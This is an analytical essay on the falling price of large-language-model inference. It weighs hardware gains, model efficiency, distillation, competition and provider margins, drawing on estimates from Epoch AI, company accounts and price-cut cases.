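Attention also affects the cost of reading long prompts, because comparing every token with every other takes four times as much work when the prompt doubles in length. Epoch AI measured how long recent models take to produce their first token as prompts get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the delay grew faster than the length of the prompt, as expected from this kind of comparison. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 behaved very differently. OpenAI also doubles its price per prompt token for requests with more than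 272,000 prompt tokens, while Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length. Different attention designs could explain the differences in both delay and price, but the companies' chips and pricing decisions may also differ.

Training can also prepare a model for low-bit number formats. If a provider rounds the weights of a finished model to 4 bits, the answers may get worse. A developer can avoid much of the damage by rounding the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. Appenzeller estimates that going from 16 bits to 4 makes inference at least four times as efficient.

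Part of this saving does not depend on new chips. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B fits on a single H100 because its weights are stored in 4-bit form, even though the chip does not support 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the weights would take up about 240 GB, filling three H100s.

### The same score with fewer tokens

For reasoning models, the number of tokens can matter as much as the cost of each one. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter on inference costs compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% at high reasoning effort. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million tokens at low effort.

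GPT-5.2 used 8.6 times fewer tokens than the older model, but the whole test was only about three times cheaper, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. The shorter answers account for all of the saving, equivalent to costs falling about 5× a year.

Chips may still have contributed. GPT-5.2 may be a larger model that does more computation per token, and its price might have been higher still on older chips. The two models also ran at different effort settings. A buyer who kept using high effort would have received better answers but might not have saved any money.

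Developers can train models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out steps, so some tasks that used to need long reasoning now need much less. Epoch AI adds that this ability may require larger models, which would use fewer tokens but cost more per token.

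Shorter reasoning also makes each token cheaper to generate, because the chip reads less conversation memory per token. Ignoring the prompt, halving the length of the reasoning halves both the number of tokens and the average amount of conversation memory read for each one, so the total amount read falls to a quarter.

### The size of the leading models since GPT-4

From 2018 to 2023, the leading models grew quickly. Erdil puts OpenAI's GPT-1 at 117 million parameters, GPT-3 at 175 billion and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. The trend then reversed. By the end of 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

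These estimates support the case for better models less than they seem to. Erdil based them largely on prices and speeds, so using them to explain the fall in price would be circular. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which was also fast, at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user. Erdil calculated how cheaply H200s could serve smaller versions of GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of its size, give or take a factor of two. If OpenAI had cut its margin or improved its software more than Erdil assumed, this method would underestimate the model's size.

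Open models avoid this problem because their developers publish the sizes. Erdil points out that Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, performed better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

Erdil expected the shrinking to end, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The leading companies still don't publish their models' sizes, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates them without using prices. Li asked models some 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model has to store such facts in its parameters, so the number of correct answers roughly indicates its size. Li calibrated the method on 93 open models of known size.

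| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6 trillion | 0.2 to 1.9 trillion |

The leading models have very likely grown since 2024, although estimates of their size are uncertain. GPT-4o answered 65% of the questions and GPT-5.5 answered 83%, a gap that corresponds to about 12 times as many parameters on Li's scale. The largest estimates are especially uncertain because only two of the open models used for calibration have more than about a trillion parameters. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

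Smaller flagship models can therefore help explain lower prices in 2023 and 2024, but not lower prices since then. The cost of reaching an older score can still keep falling, because it depends on the cheapest model that can match that score, not on the size of the newest flagship.

### Do the savings carry over to real work?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and small models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Epoch AI acknowledges in its newsletter that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the rapid fall in costs may partly reflect how researchers measure ability. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily when a task differs from the tasks they were trained on.

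Suppose an older model completes a task for $1, and a distilled model with the same benchmark score costs $0.10 per task. The saving on the benchmark is tenfold. If the distilled model fails at 30% of real tasks that the older model could do, and the user sends those to the older model, the average cost is $0.10 + 0.3 × $1 = $0.40, so the real saving is 2.5-fold. It is smaller if the user also has to spend time finding the failures.

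Li's results show that small models lack factual knowledge. Across 30 open models, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month for models of the same size. Scores on Li's factual questions rose by only 0.13 points a month across 100 open models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If factual knowledge had followed the density trend, these scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

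Li explains the difference by arguing that better training can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but each unrelated fact still takes up space. A small new model that matches a large old one on reasoning will therefore usually store fewer facts. A provider can let the model search for missing facts, but the search results add prompt tokens, which raise the cost of each answer.

High benchmark scores do not guarantee good results at work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index. The result shows that a benchmark can miss much of what real work requires, though it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

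Epoch AI also thinks it likely that models below some number of parameters cannot have strong general abilities as agents, however developers distill them. If so, the savings from shrinking models will slow as models approach that size, which Epoch AI does not specify. After allowing for these problems, it still considers a fall of 5× to 10× a year very fast.

### What the models owe to the chips

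Defenders of the hardware explanation can accept that models need much less arithmetic and still argue that chips made the saving possible. A mixture-of-experts model uses a small share of its parameters for each token, but the provider has to keep all of them in fast memory. Li found that a model's total number of parameters predicts its factual knowledge better than the number active for each token, so developers can't simply drop the parameters that are usually inactive.

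Kolibri-1's weights take up about 78 GB in 8-bit form, which leaves only 2 GB free on an H100. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed but would have 63 GB left for conversations. To serve more than a few users on an H100, the provider would need a second one or a lower-bit version of the model, even though the model needs very little arithmetic.

The effect is larger for DeepSeek R1. In SemiAnalysis' comparison at 100 tokens per second per user, serving it cost about 20 times as much on H100s as on the linked racks of GB200s. A provider using H100s at that speed would have lost most of the benefit of the model's design.

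Chips also affect which models developers build. Erdil expects the best model size to grow as hardware improves, because larger models gain more from a bigger inference budget. Some of the benefit of better chips would then go into better answers instead of lower prices. Better chips also make it cheaper to overtrain a small model, but that saving doesn't appear in the cost of serving it.

However, DeepSeek served a large sparse model on H800s, without the new linked racks, at about $0.30 per million written tokens, though each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. The racks were therefore necessary for serving tokens cheaply only at higher speeds.

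## The case that competition and margins explain the decline

Better chips, software and models all lower the cost of serving an answer. Customers see only the price, though, and a provider can cut its price while its costs stay the same. If a million tokens cost $1 to produce and the provider lowers its price from $5 to $1.25, the price falls fourfold without any technical progress. Economists therefore treat a falling price as evidence of falling costs only if they know what happened to the markup:

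> fall in price = fall in cost × fall in markup

In this example, the cost stays the same and the markup falls by a factor of four, from 5 to 1.25. Companies usually report gross margin instead, which is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of what they sold. A markup of 5 is a gross margin of 80%, and a markup of 1.25 is one of 20%.

A company can charge a high markup while it is the only one selling a capability. Once rivals catch up, they can undercut the first seller. Like distillation, this could explain why the price of a given benchmark score falls fastest at first.

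A provider can also sell below cost to win customers, with investors covering the loss. The markup is then less than 1. The price falls when the subsidy begins and rises when it ends, even if the cost of serving a token stays the same.

### The premium for reasoning

Reasoning models are an example of a new capability that sold at a premium. When OpenAI released o1 in the third quarter of 2024, it charged $15 per million prompt tokens, about 83 times the $0.18 that Du gives as the price of non-reasoning models in that quarter. DeepSeek entered the market in early 2025 with R1 at $0.55, 96% less than o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive.

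This conclusion goes too far. DeepSeek's low price is good evidence that DeepSeek could serve a reasoning model cheaply, but OpenAI may have had a larger model with higher costs. The premium also returned in the second quarter of 2025, when reasoning models in Du's data again cost 23 times as much as the others. Either they offered something R1 did not, or they cost more to serve, and we cannot tell which from list prices alone.

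### Comparing open and closed models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable chips can host the model. Several companies then sell the same product, and a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to the others. The developer of a closed model controls who can sell it, so it doesn't face this competition.

Gundlach and colleagues use this difference to look for the effect of competition. They expect the prices of open models to stay close to the cost of the chips, and so to follow mainly technical progress. The prices of closed models should also follow changes in margins. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, shrinking margins could be the reason.

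Closed models got cheaper slightly faster than open ones. The difference was clearest among models that scored 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, where closed models suddenly became much cheaper and open models did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused the drop. Open models usually match the abilities of closed ones within a few months to a year, so a purely technical advance should have appeared in both groups before long.

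The evidence is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues could not fit a good trend to this range of scores. One company could also have found a cheaper way to build models and kept it secret, which would lower the prices of closed models without any change in margins. The comparison covers only science and mathematics, because almost all the models with results on the software engineering test were closed. It also assumes that the hosts of open models earn small margins, which may not be true of at least one host.

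### What one host of DeepSeek R1 earns

The cloud company Crusoe served DeepSeek R1 at about 36 tokens per second per user. Patel and colleagues compared Crusoe's prices with the costs they measured on their own test systems at about the same speed.

| | Prompt tokens | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million | $1.35 | $5.40 |
| Estimated cost per million, at most | $0.226 | $2.955 |
| Markup | 6.0 | 1.8 |
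| Gross margin | 83% | 45% |

Crusoe's overall margin depends on the ratio of prompt tokens to tokens the model writes. If customers send eight prompt tokens for every written token, Crusoe earns $16.20 and spends $4.76 per million written tokens. Its revenue is then 3.4 times what it spends, a gross margin of 71%. With equal numbers of prompt and written tokens, the margin would be 53%.

These estimates rest on several assumptions:

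- Crusoe uses H200s or newer chips and the best available serving methods. Older chips or software would raise its costs.
- The chips are always working at full load. Patel and colleagues make no allowance for downtime or weak demand.
- No request reuses a stored prompt. Reuse would lower Crusoe's costs, and its margin would rise unless it passed the saving on to customers.
- Crusoe pays as little for its chips as a very large cloud company that owns them. A smaller company may pay more.

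The assumption about full load matters most. At half load, each token would cost twice as much. Crusoe's margin on prompt tokens would fall to 67%, and it would lose money on written tokens, which would cost $5.91 per million to produce. With eight prompt tokens for each written one, its overall margin would still be 41%, and it would break even at about 29% of full load.

Crusoe may therefore earn a good margin on a model that anyone can host. If so, the prices of open models can also fall because margins shrink, and comparing open and closed models would understate the effect of competition.

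### Did competition take over in May 2024?

Du argues that technology drove the fall in prices until May 2024 and that competition then took over and sped it up. The argument rests on a Chow test, which checks whether a trend changed at a particular date. The test fits one line to the logarithm of all the prices, then fits separate lines to the prices before and after the date. It then measures how much better the two lines fit:

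> F = ((E₁ − E₂) ÷ 2) ÷ (E₂ ÷ 56)

Here E₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line and E₂ is the sum with two. The second line adds two parameters, and the 56 is Du's 60 prices minus the four parameters of the two lines. Du tried every candidate date and chose the one with the highest F, May 1, 2024. Sixteen of the prices came before that date and 44 after. The F was 5.74, with a p-value of 0.005. An F that size means splitting the line reduced the sum of squared errors by about 17%.

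Du's p-value of 0.005 makes the break look more certain than it is, because it would be correct only if Du had chosen the date before looking at the data. Searching for the best date makes a high F more likely by chance, so the 5% threshold rises from about 3.2 to about 5.9 when the search covers the middle 70% of the data. Du's result falls just short of that. The date is also uncertain, because July 2024 scores almost as well, with an F of 5.29.

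Even a clear break in the price trend would not show what caused it. Du points to three events around that time. OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million prompt tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4. DeepSeek entered the market with V2 at $0.14, and OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. These releases increased competition, but the new models were probably also much cheaper to run. The test also does not adjust for quality, so adding a small, cheap model to the sample lowers the trend even if no company cuts a price.

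Du's other results do not fit the competition explanation well. An index of the quality available per dollar rose about fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year, when competition should have been pushing prices down faster. Du attributes the 2024 jump to technology. However, the index uses list prices and quality scores, so a cut in the cheapest seller's margin would look the same as a technical advance.

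The market became less concentrated, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share, and it equals 10,000 for a monopoly. Du estimates that the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. More than half of that drop in the index came before the second quarter of 2024, so competition was already growing well before the supposed break. Lower concentration makes smaller margins plausible, but the index doesn't measure margins.

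Du's test cannot show that competition sped up the decline. Separating the effect of competition from that of technology would require cost data or a case where competition changed and costs did not, and the test has neither.

### OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, by 80%, from $1.00 to $0.20 per million prompt tokens and from $6.00 to $1.20 per million written tokens. This is a better test because the model stayed the same. The cut came only three weeks after the model's launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

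OpenAI attributes the price cut to greater efficiency. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes the engineering but gives figures for only two of the improvements. Better low-level code reduced the cost of serving by 20%, and better speculative decoding made token generation over 15% more efficient. If the two gains multiply, they cut costs by a factor of about 1.4. The price fell by a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 unexplained.

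Other savings could fill some of this gap. OpenAI says that spreading requests more evenly over its chips "dramatically reduced" costs, but gives no figure. News reports that month described a method that halved the cost of running OpenAI's models. If that halving accounts for all of OpenAI's savings, a factor of 2.5 remains unexplained. A fivefold saving within weeks is possible, as NVIDIA reported one for DeepSeek V4, but that project started from public software that was still immature.

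OpenAI also cut prices unevenly. The mid-sized model, Terra, became 20% cheaper, and the price of the largest, Sol, did not change. Much of the efficiency work OpenAI describes was on software that serves all three models, so it should have lowered the cost of each. OpenAI may have used some of the savings on Sol to make it faster rather than cheaper. It introduced a mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

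Competition offers a simple explanation for the difference. Axios reports that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices, and a small model like Luna is easier to replace with one of these than Sol is. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also attributes the cut to competition. OpenAI probably gave up some margin on Luna, but nobody outside the company can tell how much without knowing its costs. OpenAI may also have set Luna's launch price unusually high.

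The cut also accounts for much of the progress OpenAI reports for Luna. OpenAI says a task on Luna costs about 6 cents for every dollar it cost on comparable models a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. At Luna's launch price, the same task would have cost about 30 cents, only about a threefold fall.

### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Company accounts can show whether margins shrank. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, contained the first detailed public accounts from a leading AI laboratory. The company added third-quarter results in November.

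Anthropic's accounts leave out how many tokens it processed and its revenue and cost per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Anthropic does report how much it spent on computing and infrastructure, but that total also covers training and research.

The table combines quarterly figures from Strauss and O'Reilly and from Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, with half-year totals from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The compute costs for the first two quarters follow from the half-year total and the growth rate from the first quarter to the second.

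| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

By these figures, Anthropic had 42% of its third-quarter revenue left after paying for all its computing. Some of that computing was used to train models, so the share left after paying only for serving customers must have been higher. On average, therefore, Anthropic was not selling tokens for less than the chips cost, although it could still have subsidized particular products or customers.

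Anthropic's other costs of selling tokens included payments to the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40% of its revenue came through these marketplaces, but Strauss and O'Reilly note that it does not disclose how much it pays each company. PitchBook (2026), writing before the accounts were public, estimated a gross margin of only about 44% for the second quarter. All of Anthropic's computing took 48% of revenue that quarter, which left 52% before other costs, so the marketplace payments might explain the lower estimate. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, derives a much higher margin from the filing. If that is the margin on serving customers, most of the computing budget went to training and research.

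#### Did the margin rise or fall?

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing tripled, from $0.58 in the first nine months of 2025 to $1.77 in the same months of 2026. Sacra reports that revenue rose from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion between those periods, while spending on computing rose from $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion.

If Anthropic used the same share of its computing to serve customers in both years, its markup on serving also tripled. Its costs must then have fallen three times as much as its prices. For example, a fivefold fall in price would require a 15-fold fall in cost. In that case, competition could not explain any of the fall in price, because the markup rose.

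But the share used for serving probably grew as customers arrived. If serving cost 40% of revenue in both years, Anthropic would have spent $1.0 billion on serving in 2025 and $13.3 billion in 2026, leaving $3.4 billion and $5.5 billion for everything else. These numbers fit the accounts equally well, but the margin on serving would not have changed, so costs would have fallen exactly as fast as prices. Sacra similarly warns that the ratio of revenue to computing costs does not establish a gross margin.

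The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to competition or technology. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic, which usually commits to computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% while its computing costs rose 64%, so it earned much more from the capacity it had already ordered.

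Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If the short-term computing cost 50% more, paying the long-term rate would have saved about $1.7 billion and brought computing back to its second-quarter share of revenue, 48%. The higher rates Anthropic paid for chips could therefore explain the entire fall in the margin, without any pressure on its own prices.

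The accounts thus give no clear sign that competition reduced Anthropic's margin on serving, but they do not rule it out, since that margin could have been very high in 2025. They also cover only one company, and OpenAI's price cut for Luna suggests that smaller models face stronger competition.

### The most that margins could explain

A provider can lower its prices by accepting a smaller margin, but only so far before it starts losing money. A company with a gross margin of 80% can cut its price fivefold before it sells at cost, and one with a margin of 90% can cut it tenfold. Spread over three years, that one-time tenfold cut amounts to about 2.2× a year, well below the 5× to 10× a year that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

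Margins could explain more of the decline over a short period or for a single model, but they cannot explain the thousandfold fall in price from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-3's arithmetic alone would cost about $0.098 per million tokens on an H100, so a provider selling it at the Llama model's price of $0.06 would lose money on every token.

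## How much cheaper computing became for those who serve models

Estimates of how much chips contributed to the price decline differ partly because they use different measures of chip performance. A dollar bought 30% to 50% more computing each year, measured by the arithmetic speeds on specification sheets. The newest systems improved several times faster than that when measured by the number of AI agents a chip can serve. Providers get the full benefit of either gain only if the hourly price of chips stays the same.

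### Arithmetic per dollar

Epoch AI has measured performance per dollar in two ways. For a series from 2024, it took the price of an eight-chip NVIDIA server at each chip's release, divided it by eight and adjusted for inflation. By this measure, performance per dollar rose by about 30% a year. The method counts a new chip in full from its release date, even if hardly anyone owns one yet.

In 2026, Epoch AI instead weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it:

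> performance per dollar in a quarter = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit values as on 16-bit values gets the same score for both.

Chips are scored here by value for money, with an H100 at its 2025 price scoring 1. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on the H100 and H200, which scored 0.90, and $7.7 billion on the GB200, which scored 1.72. The average weighted by spending was (0.90 × 19.6 + 1.72 × 7.7) ÷ 27.3, or about 1.13. The GB200 was almost twice as good value as the older chips, but buyers still spent most of their money on the older ones.

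Across 24 chips from NVIDIA and its rivals, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, but performance per dollar then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Blackwell chips.

Some of the steepest declines in inference prices came while computing performance per dollar was improving slowly. Between March 2023 and November 2024, the lowest price for a model matching GPT-4's score on the MMLU test fell about 62-fold, according to Appenzeller. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2024, the average computing performance that buyers got per dollar rose only 1.4-fold.

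None of the growth came from a shift toward Google's and Amazon's own chips, which score far higher on this scale than NVIDIA's. For the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between the first and last quarters of the series, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

### What the H100 added

The H100 contributed little by this measure. In late 2023 it scored 0.82 and the A100 scored 0.65, so a dollar spent on H100s bought about 1.26 times as much performance as one spent on A100s. That is a gain of about 12% a year over the two years between the chips' releases.

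The gain is small because NVIDIA charged much more for the newer chip. In Epoch AI's chip sales data, one H100 counts as about 3.2 A100s, but an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and an A100 about $12,000. The sales data use a price of $25,000 for the H100, which would raise its advantage in computing per dollar from 1.26× to about 1.5×.

Generating tokens depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing speed, and the H100 has only about 1.7 times as much bandwidth as the A100. At 2023 purchase prices, the H100 provided a third less bandwidth per dollar than the A100.

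This fits a longer pattern in which computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Specification sheets that emphasize arithmetic speed would therefore have overstated the gains for work limited by memory bandwidth. Bandwidth has since grown faster, increasing fourfold from the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in 2024.

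A provider's costs also include servers, networks and buildings, and many providers rent their chips. The H100 looks better at some of the rental prices used earlier:

| Prices of the A100 and H100 | H100's price relative to the A100 | Arithmetic per dollar, relative to the A100 | Memory bandwidth per dollar, relative to the A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase in 2023: $12,000 and $30,000 | 2.5× | 1.3× | 0.7× |
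| Azure's list prices: $3.67 and $6.98 an hour | 1.9× | 1.7× | 0.9× |
| Rents assumed by Erdil: $1.50 and $2 an hour | 1.3× | 2.4× | 1.3× |

The table compares the two chips at the same number of bits per value. A provider that used 16-bit numbers on the A100 and moved to 8-bit numbers on the H100 doubled the H100's advantage in arithmetic per dollar, to about 2.5× even at 2023 purchase prices. Epoch AI's series leaves out this gain because it multiplies speed by the number of bits.

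The H100 was not always the cheapest newer chip for smaller models either. Nexithon Technologies reproduces guidance from Amazon's cloud division that compares the H100 with the L40S, a less powerful NVIDIA chip. The H100 has about 1.4 times the L40S's throughput but costs about 1.8 times as much, so each token costs about a quarter more. The guidance recommends the L40S for many mid-sized models.

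### Older chips keep serving

Providers keep using chips for years after buying them, so the average chip in service improves later than the average chip on sale. By Epoch AI's estimates, the H100 and its Chinese version, the H800, made up about 95% of the A100- and H100-class chips that NVIDIA sold in the last quarter of 2023, but only about half of those it had sold since the start of 2022. Counting A100s from 2020 and 2021 would lower that share further.

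The same lag applied to Blackwell. The table uses Epoch AI's spending figures to compare purchases at the end of each year with all purchases made since the start of 2023.

| Last quarter of | Blackwell's share of spending that quarter | Performance per dollar, chips bought that quarter | Performance per dollar, all chips bought since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2024 | 20% | 1.29 | 1.04 |
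| 2025 | 79% | 2.32 | 1.61 |

Over the two years, performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold for new purchases and 1.8-fold for the whole stock, or about 61% and 35% a year. The calculation values old chips at their original price and assumes that nobody retired any. It also counts chips from when they are sold, although many wait for a data center to be ready, which would further delay the improvement in working capacity.

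The lag affects some price series less than others. A single provider with a rack of new chips and spare capacity can set the price of a fixed level of performance while the rest of the market still uses old chips. The average price customers paid should follow the whole stock of chips more closely.

### Why more memory can matter more than more arithmetic

Serving a model uses arithmetic, memory and the links between chips together, and a gain in one can multiply a gain in another. Suppose each chip must hold 60 GB of weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves 20 GB for conversations. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 with 180 GB, which leaves 120 GB, so 2.25 times the memory gives six times the room for conversations.

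If conversations fill the memory of both chips, each chip has to read all of its memory to write one token for every user. That takes about 24 milliseconds on the H100 and 22.5 on the B200, because the B200's memory is 2.4 times as fast. Each user gets tokens slightly faster on the B200, and the chip serves six times as many users, so it produces about 6.4 times as many tokens per second.

After accounting for the B200's hourly ownership cost, which SemiAnalysis puts at 1.5 times the H100's, each token would be about 4.3 times cheaper on the B200. In SemiAnalysis' tests of gpt-oss 120B, whose weights take up about 60 GB, tokens were 3.8 to 4.5 times cheaper. The close match is partly luck, since the tests ran at higher speeds for each user. By Epoch AI's measure of arithmetic per dollar, the B200 is only about 1.8 times better than the H100.

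The series also omits improvements from the H100 to the H200, because Epoch AI combines their sales and uses the H100's price and arithmetic speed for both. The H200's arithmetic speed is no higher than the H100's, but according to an NVIDIA figure cited in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, it runs Llama 2 70B up to 1.9 times as fast.

Epoch AI's scale can also overstate the gain from a newer chip. The GB300 scores 2.33 and the GB200 scores 1.76, mostly because the GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic faster. A provider that serves a model in 8-bit form cannot use that extra speed, although it can use the GB300's larger memory.

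#### An index built for inference

In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, the usual measure. It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could handle, expressed as a number of GB300s. The workload comes from AI agents, which typically send long prompts and so need a lot of conversation memory.

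According to Nexithon Technologies, the index rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s, although the GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The links between chips account for part of the difference. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, but that B300 still has about 13 times the capacity of an H100.

A GB300 costs about twice as much per hour as an H100, so a 25-fold gain in capacity makes the work about 13 times cheaper. H100s first appear in Epoch AI's sales data in the third quarter of 2022, and GB300s in the second quarter of 2025. A 13-fold gain over that interval is about 2.5× a year, while the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys grew about 1.4× a year.

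The index relies on a model of each chip's performance, but tests of agents have found similarly large gaps. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 could support 57.5 agents at once and an H200 only 1.4. The gap is 41-fold per chip and 24-fold per megawatt. With so few agents on each chip, the H200 could do almost no batching, so the comparison measures it at the high end of its cost range.

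Equipment around the chips can change the result too. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius on a server with eight B300s. Adding shared flash storage for old conversation memory raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without that storage, 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the test shows how much a comparison of chips alone can leave out.

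#### What the growth in capacity implies about cost

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×.

Older chips delay growth in the capacity to run agents much less than they delay growth in arithmetic, because new chips provide most of the capacity that the index measures once they make up a modest share of a fleet. In a fleet with ten H100s for every GB300, the GB300s provide only a fifth of the 8-bit arithmetic but about 70% of the capacity to run agents.

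Agent capacity per dollar of chips grew roughly 2.7× a year, less than the 4.6× figure because buyers also spent more on chips. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6, the growth in total computing power, gives a gain of about 1.8× in capacity per unit of arithmetic. Arithmetic per dollar across all chips bought since 2023 rose about 1.55× during 2025. Multiplying these two gains gives the 2.7× estimate.

This estimate is probably somewhat high. The two periods only partly overlap, and the gain in arithmetic per dollar already includes the GB300's faster 4-bit operations, while Li's computing figure uses 8-bit ones.

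The gain of 2.7× a year also applies to large models with long prompts. The cheapest model to reach an older benchmark score is usually small, and small models gain much less from large memories and 72-chip racks. SemiAnalysis found that moving from the H200 to the B200 made Llama 3.3 70B only about 1.4 times cheaper to serve. The 2.7× figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for coding agents since 2025, but it would greatly overstate how much chips lowered the price of reaching GPT-3's or GPT-4's scores up to 2024.

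### Rents, scarcity and NVIDIA's margin

A faster chip saves a renter money only if its rent rises proportionally less than its throughput. Better chips should also push down the rents of older ones, because customers can compare the cost per token on each. A GB200 costs $1.86 an hour and handles about eight times as many tokens as an H100 on gpt-oss 120B, so an H100 would have to rent for about $0.23 an hour to match its cost per token. To match a B200 on Llama 3.3 70B, an H100 would have to rent for about $0.39 to $0.49 an hour. These rents are higher than the cost of the electricity an H100 uses, so an owner would keep it running.

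In practice, the rents quoted for H100s are several times as high, from about $2 an hour to Azure's list price of $6.98. Moving from Azure's price to $2 an hour cuts the cost of a token 3.5-fold on the same hardware, so a provider's contract can matter as much as its choice of chip.

Rental prices for old chips can stay high when customers cannot get enough new ones. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3× to 4× a year, while demand is growing about 10×.

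The two trends cannot both continue for long. If supply and demand started out equal, demand would be about three times supply after a year. Rents would have to rise, providers would have to ration access, or customers would have to use less than they wanted. The estimate is rough, and Emberson and Sevilla caution that the two growth rates are hard to compare directly.

Anthropic's use of expensive short-term computing contracts suggests that scarcity raised costs in the third quarter of 2026, yet OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna that same quarter. Token prices can fall while chips become more expensive because better software and models keep reducing the chip time each token needs. For example, if rents rise by 40% but each chip produces five times as many tokens per hour, the cost of a token still falls 3.6-fold. Software and models then account for more than the whole decline, because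 they would have cut the cost fivefold had rents not risen.

#### Who keeps the gain from a better chip

NVIDIA can keep part of the benefit of a new chip by charging more for it, and it has little reason to discount old chips heavily while demand is strong. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell by only 13% from 2023 to 2025. By late 2025 the Blackwell-based GB200 offered 1.76 times as much arithmetic per dollar, so an H100 would have had to sell for about $14,800, not $26,000, to match it. Buyers got better value by switching to Blackwell, and quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 fell from $19.6 billion in late 2024 to $0.6 billion a year later.

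Google's chips suggest how much NVIDIA's margin may matter. By Epoch AI's estimates, a TPU v6e does about 93% as much arithmetic as an H100 and costs Google about $4,100, roughly a sixth of the price of an H100. Google designs the chip itself and pays its manufacturing partners, so it avoids NVIDIA's margin.

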